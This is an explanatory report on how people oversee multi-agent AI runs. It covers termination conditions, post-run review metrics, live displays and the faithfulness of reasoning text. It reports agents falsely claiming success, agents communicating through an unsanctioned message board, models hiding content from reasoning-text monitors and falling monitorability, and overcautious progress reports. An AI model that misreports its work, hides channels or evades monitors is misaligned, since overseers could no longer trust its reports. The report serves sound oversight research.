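# Human oversight of multi-agent AI workflows after they stop: visible agent conversations, post-run reports, audit trails and follow-up comments

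## Agent teams and the points at which a person can step in

Human oversight of multi-agent AI workflows is the work people do to direct, watch and judge teams of AI agents that carry out a task together. These teams often finish and stop by themselves, leaving a person with a result and a long record of how the agents reached it. The person then decides whether to trust the result, repair it or send the agents back to work. Software makers offer aids for that decision, such as displays of the agents' conversation, summaries and graphs of the finished work, protected records, and comments that start another round. It is far from clear whether these aids help people catch errors or only make them feel more confident, and much of the evidence comes from small studies of a single agent or a small team.

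### Agents, messages and runs

An *agent*, in this field, is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code runner. The model by itself only produces text. To search the web it writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software carries the request out, and the search results come back as new text for the model to read. That round trip is a *tool call*. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide for developers, describes the loop that joins such steps together. The software calls the model and inspects the output. If the output contains tool calls, the software executes them and goes round again; if the model has handed the task to another agent, the software switches to that agent; if the model has given a final answer and wants no more tools, the loop ends. Everything from the request to the stop is one *run*. (Runs also end for less reassuring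 reasons, such as a limit on the number of turns.)

A *multi-agent workflow* divides a task among several agents that pass messages or files to one another. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) treats the whole workflow as a conversation: an agent receives a message, acts on it by calling a model, running code or asking a human, and replies. Many teams also have an *orchestrator*, an agent or a plain program that plans the work and decides which agent acts next. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, the orchestrator is a lead agent that splits a question into parts, creates a subagent for each part and combines their results. When the lead agent handed over work with short, vague instructions, subagents misread the task or repeated one another's searches.

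A team of agents can produce a long log even for a modest question. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, studied a team with an orchestrator and one agent each for writing code, executing it, reading files and browsing the web. The team took 71 messages to answer a question about a 1977 baseball statistic and 90 to answer one about the birthplaces of US presidents, and both answers were wrong. The logs ran to 6,368 and 7,230 words, respectively. In this report, the *trace* is the ordered record of a run's messages, reasoning text, tool calls and results, in the form a reader sees, and the *reviewer* is the person who judges the finished run.

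A reviewer cannot find out what happened in a run by running the agent team again. Anthropic reports that agents make different decisions from one run to the next even with identical prompts, so the original error may not recur, or a different one may occur.

### A supplier shortlist

In this deliberately simple, invented example, a company that ships ceramics wants a shortlist of three carton suppliers, ranked by price. Three agents work on it. The planner, which is also the orchestrator, turns the request into steps. The researcher looks up suppliers and prices on the web and enters them in a table. The checker compares the table with the researcher's notes and confirms that the ranking follows from the prices. The checker then marks the task as done, and the run stops without any human decision.

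One price is out of date. The researcher took it from last year's price list, which was still on the supplier's website. The supplier is first on the shortlist, but it has since raised the price and would not make the list at the new one. The final table gives no dates. The checker found no fault because the table matches the notes, which contain the same old price.

Real agents make similar errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants used a web-browsing agent to work out whether a family would save money with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Most often, in six of the ten, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed this but still did not arrive at the right figure.

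### Before, during and after the run

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from one large company, about how they oversee coding agents. Before a run, the developers set limits and standing instructions ("a priori control") and planned the work with the agent ("co-planning"). During the run, they could watch and interrupt but seldom did. Afterwards, they read, tested and repaired the result, which was the form of oversight they talked about most.

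In the supplier case, a person could have stepped in at any of these points, with very different chances of success. An instruction to use only prices from the current quarter would have prevented the error, but someone would have had to foresee the problem. Approving the plan would have done little, since "look up prices" is a reasonable step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one action, while an operator who sees every tool call may overlook the one that matters among hundreds.

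A person would have needed a reason to stop the run midway. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements: the agent asks before each consequential action, it acts and shows the result before anything further happens, or it runs freely and halts only on a risk signal such as sensitive data, an irreversible step or low confidence. Opening an old price list is harmless reading, so it would not count as consequential and would probably not trigger a risk signal. That leaves the second arrangement, in which a person sees the result before the run continues.

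A pause for approval and a review after the stop also differ technically. In OpenAI's software, a run waiting for approval is still the same run and resumes from its saved state. A *follow-up comment*, made on a finished run, starts new work for the agents.

A person who steps in after a run may be too late. If the planner had also had permission to place the order, the reviewer might have learned the price only after the purchase. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls an exchange notification rather than control when an irreversible action comes before the question. Review still comes in time for a shortlist that nobody has acted on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ties the form of oversight to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. It counts batch review as a legitimate form because people cannot approve each step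 of a long chain.

### Three purposes of acting afterwards

A person who opens the finished shortlist may want to correct it, determine who is accountable for it, or improve the next one. Each task requires different information.

To correct a mistake, a person needs the price, its source and its date before the company signs anything. Questions of answerability may come up a year later, and the person asking may be an outsider. That person has to know who wrote the request, who gave the researcher its instructions, who accepted the result, and whether anybody has altered the record since. A record that an organisation keeps and protects for this use is an *audit trail*. For improving later runs, the single price matters much less than whether the researcher habitually takes prices without looking at the date, which only shows across many runs.

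*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight, which overrides single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which redesigns or retrains the system, and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. One person can fill several of these roles, but work in one can interfere with another. For example, a buyer who spots the old price and types in the new one without telling anyone corrects the shortlist, but the auditor and the person who maintains the researcher's instructions don't learn of the error.

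### How to tell whether an interface helps

Gaube and colleagues argue that a reviewer can notice a problem only if the relevant information is available and the reviewer both detects it and interprets it correctly. To catch the old price, the reviewer needs a trace that contains the date of the price list, must spot that date among dozens of messages, and must realise that last year's list may no longer hold. A new display can help with one of these steps but leave the others unchanged or make them worse, so it needs to be tested on people.

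Such a test has to count two kinds of mistake separately. A *missed error* is a wrong result that the reviewer accepts as right. A *false alarm* is a right result that the reviewer rejects as wrong. (Accepting an AI system's output when one should have rejected it also goes by the name of *overreliance*.)

Suppose the three agents produce 100 shortlists, of which 20 are wrong. One reviewer judges them unaided, and an equally skilled reviewer judges the same 100 using a new summary page.

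| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong runs rejected (of 20) | 14 | 10 |
| Missed errors | 6 | 10 |
| Right runs accepted (of 80) | 60 | 76 |
| False alarms | 20 | 4 |
| Correct judgements (of 100) | 74 | 86 |
| Wrong runs among those accepted | 6 of 66 (9%) | 10 of 86 (12%) |

With the aid, correct judgements rise from 74 to 86, but missed errors also rise from 6 to 10. The increase in missed errors doesn't show in overall accuracy because right runs outnumber wrong ones four to one, so the gain on right runs outweighs the loss on wrong ones. A reviewer who accepted all 100 shortlists unread would judge 80 correctly, more than the conscientious reviewer without the aid.

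The aid removes 16 false alarms but adds 4 missed errors. Leaving time aside, it is worth using only if a missed error does less than four times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm means ten minutes of needless rechecking and a missed error means a year's contract with the wrong supplier, the aid does more harm than good.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, offers a way to take the two changes apart. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. Let $H$ be the share of wrong runs that the reviewer rejects and $FA$ the share of right runs that the reviewer rejects. Then

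$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right].$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes about 0.52 and 5% becomes about −1.64. The *sensitivity* $d'$ measures how well the reviewer tells wrong runs from right ones. The *criterion* $c$ measures how much evidence of error the reviewer needs before rejecting a run, so a higher criterion means the reviewer accepts more readily. In the constructed case, the aid raises sensitivity from 1.20 to 1.64 and the criterion from 0.08 to 0.82. The reviewer becomes better at telling good shortlists from bad ones, but also far more inclined to accept them. With the better sensitivity and the old criterion, the reviewer would have missed about 5 errors and raised about 15 false alarms, fewer of each than without the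 aid. The extra missed errors come entirely from the higher criterion.

Counting only missed errors does not solve the problem, because it rewards reviewers for rejecting every run. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a graph display of finished runs, but every run its participants reviewed contained an error. Its results therefore measure how many errors people caught, but not how many good runs they would have rejected. A small sample can also make $\Phi^{-1}(H)$ infinite, as when a reviewer sees three wrong runs and catches all three. The usual remedy is to add one half to the number caught and one to the number of wrong runs.

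The measurement should also include time and confidence. Checking that takes longer than doing the task by hand defeats the purpose, and whether a rise in confidence is good depends on correctness. In the constructed case, 91% of the shortlists that the reviewer accepted without the aid were right, compared with 88% with it. The aid therefore gives the reviewer slightly less reason to trust an accepted shortlist, even if it makes them feel surer.

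### Effect sizes and Wizard-of-Oz studies

Studies in this field are small, and many report their results as *effect sizes*, which express a difference independently of the unit of measurement. A common one is *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the individual values), then reduced slightly because small samples tend to inflate it. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

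In the last experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve people judged an agent's answers, half of which were wrong, with an ordinary trace and with a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a scale of 1 to 7 was 3.64 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new interface. This difference of 1.18 points is a large effect (g = 0.85), but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be close to zero or very large.

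Accuracy in the same experiment rose from 73% to 77%, a small effect (g = 0.18). The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that false alarms fell from two to none. If so, the gain in accuracy came entirely from participants no longer marking right answers as wrong, and they felt surer about the errors they still missed.

That experiment was also a *Wizard-of-Oz* study, meaning that researchers prepare by hand what the system appears to produce. The agent's runs were genuine, but the researchers wrote the annotations themselves. They followed the agent's own account even where it was false, so if the trace wrongly claimed that the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed it as met. In their test of the graph display, Wu and colleagues used the method to replay recorded runs as though the agent were working live. Everyone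 with the same task therefore saw the same error, which matters when agents behave differently each time. The method is weakest where the display itself is handmade, because a program that had to write the requirements and assumptions on its own might leave out the one assumption that matters, and the experiment cannot show how reviewers would fare then.

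## How a run ends by itself, and what that shows

The supplier run stopped when the checker marked the task as done. A rule that ends a run without a human decision is called a *termination condition*. Some termination conditions don't depend on whether the work is complete.

### Termination conditions

AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source software for building agent teams, documents its rules in detail. A termination condition there is a small piece of code. After each agent's response, the software hands it the new messages, and the code returns either a stop message or nothing. Microsoft's *Termination* lists eleven ready-made conditions, of which these matter most to a reviewer:

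| Condition | The run stops when | What a reviewer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Message, token or time limit | the team has used up a set number of messages, amount of text or number of seconds | Nothing about the task, which may be half done |
| Keyword | a message contains a set text, such as "TERMINATE" | An agent wrote the word, usually to declare the task done |
| Function call | an agent has used a particular tool, such as "approve" | An agent chose to use that tool |
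| Handoff | an agent passes the task to a set recipient, such as the user | The agent wants input or cannot continue |
| Outside signal | a person or another program asks for a stop | Somebody wanted the run to end |

The keyword rule can end a run by mistake because it only checks whether a word appears. In the original design, Wu and colleagues instructed an agent in plain English to reply "TERMINATE" once all tasks were complete, and the software then looked for that word. If a run stops on "APPROVE", a critic agent that writes "I cannot APPROVE this yet" would end it. A function call avoids this problem because the agent has to use the tool, not just mention it.

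Developers can join stopping conditions with "or" and "and". A team set to stop after ten messages *or* on approval will stop at ten messages even if the critic never approves. With "and", the same team continues after an early approval until it reaches ten messages, and it never stops without an approval.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined 17 agent frameworks and found that in 13 of them, the model's output normally determines when a run stops. That output may be a keyword, a call to a finishing tool, or a reply that requests no more tools. Three others use ordinary program logic, and the documentation for the last was incomplete. The study picked well-known frameworks instead of drawing a sample, so 13 of 17 is not an estimate for all agent software.

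### Stopping and resuming in AutoGen

A message limit can end a run at an arbitrary point, as Microsoft's AutoGen demonstration shows. One agent writes a haiku about the weather in Paris and a critic comments on it. The limit is three messages, including the request, so the run ends before the writer can respond to the comment. AutoGen records the stop reason as "Maximum number of messages 3 reached". When the developer starts the team again without a new task, it continues from the same point. The writer revises the poem and the critic approves it, but the limit is still the only stopping rule, so the writer sends one more message to thank the critic.

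The critic's objection was also mistaken, because it counted four syllables in the first line, "Gentle rain whispers", which has five. The writer replaced the line with another correct one, and the critic approved the change. This did no harm, but a team set to stop on "APPROVE" would have ended with a recorded approval based on a miscount.

Early versions of AutoGen let a person respond when a run was about to stop. The AutoGen tutorial describes three modes of human input: always, never, and a default called "TERMINATE", in which the software asks for input only when a termination condition is met. If the person replies, the conversation continues and the count of automatic replies resets to zero. AG2, an offshoot of AutoGen, documents the same three modes in *Human in the Loop*.

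In later versions the run ends, and the person's feedback becomes the input to the next run. Microsoft recommends this when the person may take a while to answer. The application saves the team's state to storage and loads it when the feedback arrives. The team keeps its conversation history, and if its agents take turns, the next agent in line goes first. The turn counter resets, so a team that stopped at its turn limit gets the full number of turns again each time it resumes.

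Microsoft no longer adds features to AutoGen and has left its maintenance to the community. It sends new users to Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to both AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft toolkit. Version 1.0 of Agent Framework came out on 3 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) lists saved checkpoints, human approvals, and pausing and resuming among its stable features.

### Four meanings of "finished"

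Someone who sees "finished" on a screen could think that a rule stopped the run, that the agents declared the work done, that the result is correct, or that somebody has accepted it. In the supplier example, each of these can be true without the next.

Suppose the team has a limit of 20 messages and reaches it while the researcher is still looking up the third price. The limit ends the run, even though no agent has declared the task finished. The table may still look complete if the researcher had already entered a provisional figure.

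In the original story, the agents declared the work done, but the result was wrong because the checker had relied on the researcher's notes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar case from a forecasting experiment, in which agents worked in sequence and later ones committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance. Agreement among agents is weak evidence that a result is right, for the same reason. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which looked only at runs with wrong results, lists premature consensus and ignored corrections among the causes.

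If the price list was current and the ranking is right, the shortlist is correct, but the buyer may still not accept it. They may leave it unopened for a week, or reject it because they remember a different price. A buyer in a hurry can also accept a list that is wrong or that a message limit cut short.

Software records can blur these meanings. Wang and colleagues found that OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, marks a run as "finished" when the model replies with text and doesn't request a tool. Its code defines that status as having completed the current task. A model that stops halfway to comment on its progress therefore gets the same label as one that has completed the task, although OpenHands has a separate status for stuck agents. The actual stop reason, which AutoGen returns with the result, is more useful to a reviewer.

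### Stopping too early, too late or not at all

*DIG to Heal* (2026) defines three kinds of bad stop without referring to the task's content. A team terminates early if it submits a result while work that an agent could pick up is still waiting. Termination is missing if all the work is done but no submission follows. The team is in deadlock if work remains but every active agent is waiting. Software can detect all three from the pattern of messages. These checks would have found nothing wrong with the supplier run, where every agent did its part.

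*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) gave the first large count of such failures. It developed a classification of failures, MAST, from a close reading of 150 traces and applied it to more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. Not recognising that the task was complete accounted for 12.4% of the failures, and stopping before completion accounted for 6.2%. These are shares of all recorded failures, not of runs, and the systems studied are now old. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) has since applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations and found that verification failures strongly predict a failed task.

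*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches agent code for loops without an effective limit. The program scanned 6,549 code repositories and flagged 74 cases, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. In one project, the software calls the model repeatedly and stops only if the model stops requesting web searches. It adds each exchange to the text that the model reads next. Other projects had a limit that did not cover the loop.

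Fewer than 1% of the repositories had a confirmed case, but that is probably an underestimate because the program finds only loops that are visible in the code. The study did not measure how many loops the program missed. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a separate catalogue of 63 documented incidents in working systems, including runaway loops and exhausted budgets.

An early stop that looks like success is worse for a reviewer than a loop, because a loop at least shows up in the bill. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs in which single agents served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The test environment recorded what had actually changed, so Advani could compare that record with the agent's last message. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with the agent claiming success, for example by reporting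 a refund it had never issued. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of such claims were false.

False claims made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% of those in the telephone tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently. Advani does not treat that check as the proven cause of the lower share, because only one of the three settings had it.

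### Can a model report its own progress?

If the model's own signal usually ends the run, it matters whether models can tell how far along they are. Wang and colleagues tested this on the same telephone tasks by having each model end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or completed. To find the right tag, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and checked the copy's state before looking at the model's answer.

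Eleven models ran the full set of tasks. Four of them left out the tag nearly always, and the other seven supplied it at least 93% of the time. Four successive OpenAI models gave the correct tag in these percentages of cases:

| Model | Before acting | Midway | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
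| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |

(The figures for the last two ignore a formatting fault in their replies. Counted strictly, GPT-6 Astra scores zero throughout.)

The older models lost track of the task's stage midway through. Among the five models that did worst at that point, 82–90% of the wrong but readable tags named a stage that the task had already left, and the other 10–18% marked the task as complete too soon. GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes midway, but it often reported completed tasks as unfinished. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 did this too. Some of these reports may be a matter of interpretation, since a customer's problem may reasonably count as unsolved when the model has just transferred them to a human. Excessive caution creates extra work, whereas a premature "completed" can leave a reviewer with an unfinished result.

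A second test used 12 scripted tasks, frozen at set points so that every model faced the same situation. In one example, the model has moved a meeting but has not yet told the participants. Six of the seven models reported correctly more often at the end than earlier, by 29 to 89 percentage points. In many of their failures, they gave no report or made another tool call when a report was due. A reminder at the end of the prompt improved results by at most 9.3 points.

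Wang and colleagues tested one variation that is directly relevant to teams, although each model worked alone. They removed the tool needed for the remaining step and told the model that another system was responsible for that step. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the task was as unfinished as before. Agents in a team are often in the same position. For example, the supplier researcher cannot approve the ranking and expects the checker to do so, so "completed" from the researcher may mean only that its own part is finished.

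The stopping rule also affected results. Wang and colleagues tested eight models on the tasks under two set-ups, one that relied on the progress tag and one that handed control back whenever the model requested no tool. The completion rate was 13 percentage points lower under the first. Only 1.6% of its runs stopped on a premature "completed", but 22.7% stopped because the tag was missing. Under the second, 45.5% of runs stalled when the model wrote a message instead of acting. The set-ups also differed in their instructions, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole gap. Wang and colleagues recommend checking a progress report against the actual state of the task wherever software can read that state.

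### What a stop cannot undo

Suppose the planner could also write to suppliers and place the order. By the time the run stops, a supplier may have read the message, and the company can then only send a correction. The company may be able to recover a payment, but that takes a second transaction and the supplier's cooperation. A changed file is easier to repair if someone kept the earlier version, though a colleague may have used the new one by then.

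AutoGen's saved state contains the agents' conversation but not the state of the outside systems they acted on, and resetting a team to a checkpoint has the same limit. Resuming can therefore repeat an action. If the conversation was saved before the planner placed an order, the resumed planner has no record of the order and may place it again. Hou and colleagues list repeated outside effects of this kind among the dangers of endless loops.

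A termination condition usually triggers too late to prevent such effects. AutoGen checks its conditions after an agent's whole response, which may include several tool calls. A rule that stops the run on the function "place order" triggers only after that function returns its result, when the order has already been placed. A stop button that uses the outside-signal condition also has to wait for the current agent to finish its response.

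Approval has to come after the model requests a tool and before the software runs it. In AutoGen, asking for human input in the middle of a run blocks the whole team and leaves it in a state that can't be saved or resumed, so Microsoft advises doing this only for quick decisions, such as a yes-or-no button. With a handoff, the planner instead ends the run before ordering, the application saves the state, and the buyer answers the next morning, but this works only if the planner does hand over. Agent Framework supports both approvals and checkpoints in all its team arrangements, which should make longer waits practical.

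An approval request may also show less than a review of the whole run would. The buyer, for example, sees a supplier, a quantity and a price, but not the date of the price list.

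## Watching the agents' conversation

A *live display* shows the buyer the agents' work during a run, whereas an approval request interrupts the run to show a single action. The display can include the messages that agents send one another, their tool calls and the results, the state of the plan, and the *reasoning text* (or chain of thought) that a model writes before it answers or acts.

These materials vary in reliability as evidence. A tool call records an action the software took. A message between agents is also direct evidence, since the receiving agent reads and works from that text. A plan step marked "done" is only as reliable as the agent or program that marked it. Reasoning text looks like a model's account of how it reached its next step, but that account can be wrong.

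### Who sees what

Microsoft's documentation says that Agent 365, a product for managing a company's agents, displays an agent's activity in sessions. Each session begins with a trigger, such as an email, and lists the actions that follow. It also shows a title, a short AI-written summary, a start time, a status (running, completed or failed) and, optionally, the agent's "thought process". Everything in one email thread counts as one session, but a session in the chat program Teams ends after 30 minutes without activity, so a job that someone resumes after a longer break would appear as two sessions.

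Ordinary users see only their own sessions with an agent. A manager whom the company assigns to the agent sees all of its sessions, and administrators can monitor every agent through Microsoft's security software. Restricting users to their own sessions protects colleagues' privacy but limits what a reviewer can learn. The buyer in the supplier example would see the run that produced the shortlist, but not an earlier one in which the same researcher agent took an outdated price while working for another department.

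### A stream, a set of goals or a timeline

The simplest display is a raw stream that shows every message as it arrives. Readers have to keep up with it and pick out what matters themselves. The log of the failed baseball question would take nearly half an hour to read at an ordinary pace. Much of a stream may also be noise. In *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, Hildebrandt (2026) describes "echo loops", in which one agent answers a person, a second answers the first, and the exchange continues although nobody needs it. Hildebrandt also warns that a system people must read continuously "has merely transferred work from analysis to monitoring". The paper is a design argument about agents that support the staff of a nuclear power plant, and it does not include a user study.

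*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) hides most of the agents' conversation on purpose. The user describes a task, such as a trip to San Francisco, and the orchestrator splits it into goals (flight, hotel, itinerary) that the user can edit before work starts. The software turns each goal into conditions that a program can check. During the run, the screen shows progress on each goal, not the individual steps. If the outbound flight clashes with an evening show, the software flags both goals and pauses only the affected branches of the work. The user can open a panel that shows the agents' tasks, their tool calls and some suggested repairs.

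OrchVis also gives each goal a score:

$$S = \frac{\text{hard conditions met}}{\text{all hard conditions}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{soft conditions met}}{\text{all soft conditions}}$$

Hard conditions must hold, soft ones are preferences, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preferences. A plan that breaks a hard condition can still score higher than one that meets them all. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a plan that meets three of four hard conditions and every preference scores 1.25, while a plan that meets all four hard conditions and no preferences scores 1. A viewer should therefore first check the separate yes-or-no flag that OrchVis reports for each goal.

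In the supplier example, the hard conditions might be that the table has three suppliers, each with a price, in ascending order of price. The shortlist meets all three conditions, so the goal would count as achieved and OrchVis would hide the steps, including the one in which the researcher opened last year's price list. The buyer could have required prices from the current quarter, but would have had to think of that beforehand. Zhou has not yet tested the system with users.

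A timeline suits someone who returns after the agents have worked for a while. The reader can filter it by agent, time or type of event, and so see all the researcher's price lookups together. With the dates side by side, the old list would be easier to notice than it is among dozens of messages. Hildebrandt lists questions that such a reader would want to ask: what has changed since I left, what do the agents disagree about, which claims rest on current data, and which assumptions are out of date? The reader can answer the last two by filtering only if the software stores a source and a time with every tool result. Hildebrandt also proposes a suitable test, in which operators enter a running session after an absence and have to identify the plant's status, the unresolved issues and the evidence for each claim.

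### What people do with a live stream

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in summer 2025 seldom watched their agents live. Most never looked for an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway was also unreliable. One developer's agent did not get back on track after a correction, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start over.

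Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers didn't need live monitoring because they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. That explanation would not apply to a team of agents that works for hours, where an early warning is more useful and watching is more tedious.

When they reviewed the work afterwards, the developers relied on four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done, took passed tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed.

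Each shortcut would have let the old carton price through. The plan was sensible, and the checker's comparison of the table with the notes was in effect a test, which the table passed. A second researcher agent might have found the same price list. One participant did see that relying on tests works only if the specification behind them captures everything the manager or designer wants.

The interviews cannot show how often the shortcuts fail, because they record what developers said about their work and not the errors they missed. Most of the developers worked at the company that employed the researchers, and most participants had generous budgets and early access to new tools.

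### From reading to overseeing

Overseeing agents by reading their conversation to learn what they did and why relies on three separate properties of the conversation. It is *readable* if a person can follow the text in the time available. It is *complete* if the agents have no other channel through which they influence one another. It is *faithful* if the text reflects what drives the agents' behaviour.

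A conversation can have one of these properties without the others. Short messages in plain English are readable, but they leave out everything important if the agents settle it in a shared file. A full dump of every message and file may be complete but too long for anyone to read.

Users cannot easily tell from the display whether it shows everything the agents did. Microsoft advises users who cannot see an expected action to ask the developer whether the software logged it correctly, so a gap may mean that nothing happened or that nothing was recorded. Side conversations can also hide contradictions. In one of Hildebrandt's examples, agents in one thread assume that a pump is available while agents in another have already established that it is not. Each thread makes sense when read alone. Hildebrandt still recommends a backstage channel, in which a small evaluator decides after each turn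 who should speak next, provided that people can audit it.

Agents can find channels that their developers didn't build and may not know about. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board. A reader may notice that the display is missing a channel if an agent acts on information that doesn't appear there. But an agent would leave no such clue if it received an instruction elsewhere and then gave a plausible reason of its own for its action.

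### Does the reasoning text reflect the reasons?

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model changes its answer to B, they check whether its reasoning text mentions the remark. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes another failure, in which a model makes a mistake in its written working but still reaches the right answer without writing down a correction. A reviewer who spots the mistake might reject a sound result.

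The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which leading models could answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" The paper's own method also revealed cases where the reasoning text left out important parts of the decision.

A good counterargument is that if a model cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps, the decisive steps have to be in the text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found evidence that fits this in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. On hard competition mathematics problems, the reasoning almost always contained at least one step that substantially changed the model's likely answer. This happened less often on easier problems. The reasoning behind a difficult decision may therefore be more informative than the reasoning behind a routine one, such as opening a price list.

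Newer models can do more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested which mathematics problems models could solve without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested before it was about 6 minutes. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning text when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

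In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker of OpenAI concluded that models' control over their own reasoning text was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. But by September, the company's model card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reported a "substantial decrease" in how well its reasoning text could be monitored. OpenAI points out that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that it has found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI still expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. It bases this on two imperfect indicators, how well models reason without writing and how well they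 control what they write.

Reasoning text is still worth reading for signs of a problem, but the absence of such signs doesn't show that nothing went wrong. If the researcher writes "I can't find this year's list, so I'll use last year's", the buyer should act on it, but the researcher may also use the old list without saying so. Tool calls are a better check here because they show which page the agent opened, regardless of the reasons it gave. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) accordingly defines monitorability in terms of a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence.

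### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Even a faithful text helps only if people interpret it correctly. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each answered 50 questions about the reasoning texts that two models had written for simple maths problems. Each question marked a target sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences, when deleted, had made the model write a different target sentence. Participants were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was correct only about 40% of the time.

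In one problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice is the earlier filler sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because deleting it made the model write a different next sentence. A reader might well pick the sentence that restates the problem and includes the figure, but deleting that one didn't have this effect, presumably because the model could still get the figure from the problem itself. The experiment therefore shows that people misjudge what influences a model's next sentence, whereas a reviewer usually wants to know what influenced its answer.

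Du and colleagues measured the effect on the answer. They cut a reasoning text off at some point, let the model continue from there 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same one step later. The importance of a step $a$ after the text $s$ is the difference,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the probability of reaching the original answer before the step and $Q(s,a)$ the probability after it. In one geometry problem, two steps both begin with "Alternatively, maybe" and both look like routine self-checks. The first made no difference. The second uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%, so its importance was 0.42.

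The judges in this study were AI models. Capable ones picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. A model trained for the task came much closer to that limit on texts that ended in a wrong answer, but still did poorly on texts that ended in a right one. This is mildly encouraging for someone looking for the cause of a known error. The results come from mathematics and from small models, so they may not hold for a large model that browses the web.

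A reviewer who gets past these obstacles still has to decide whether the result is correct. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between the faithfulness of reasoning and the correctness of the answer across the models and tasks it examined. In the supplier example, the researcher could have faithfully recorded that the price came from the supplier's own website, and the price would still have been out of date.

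### What live watching is good for

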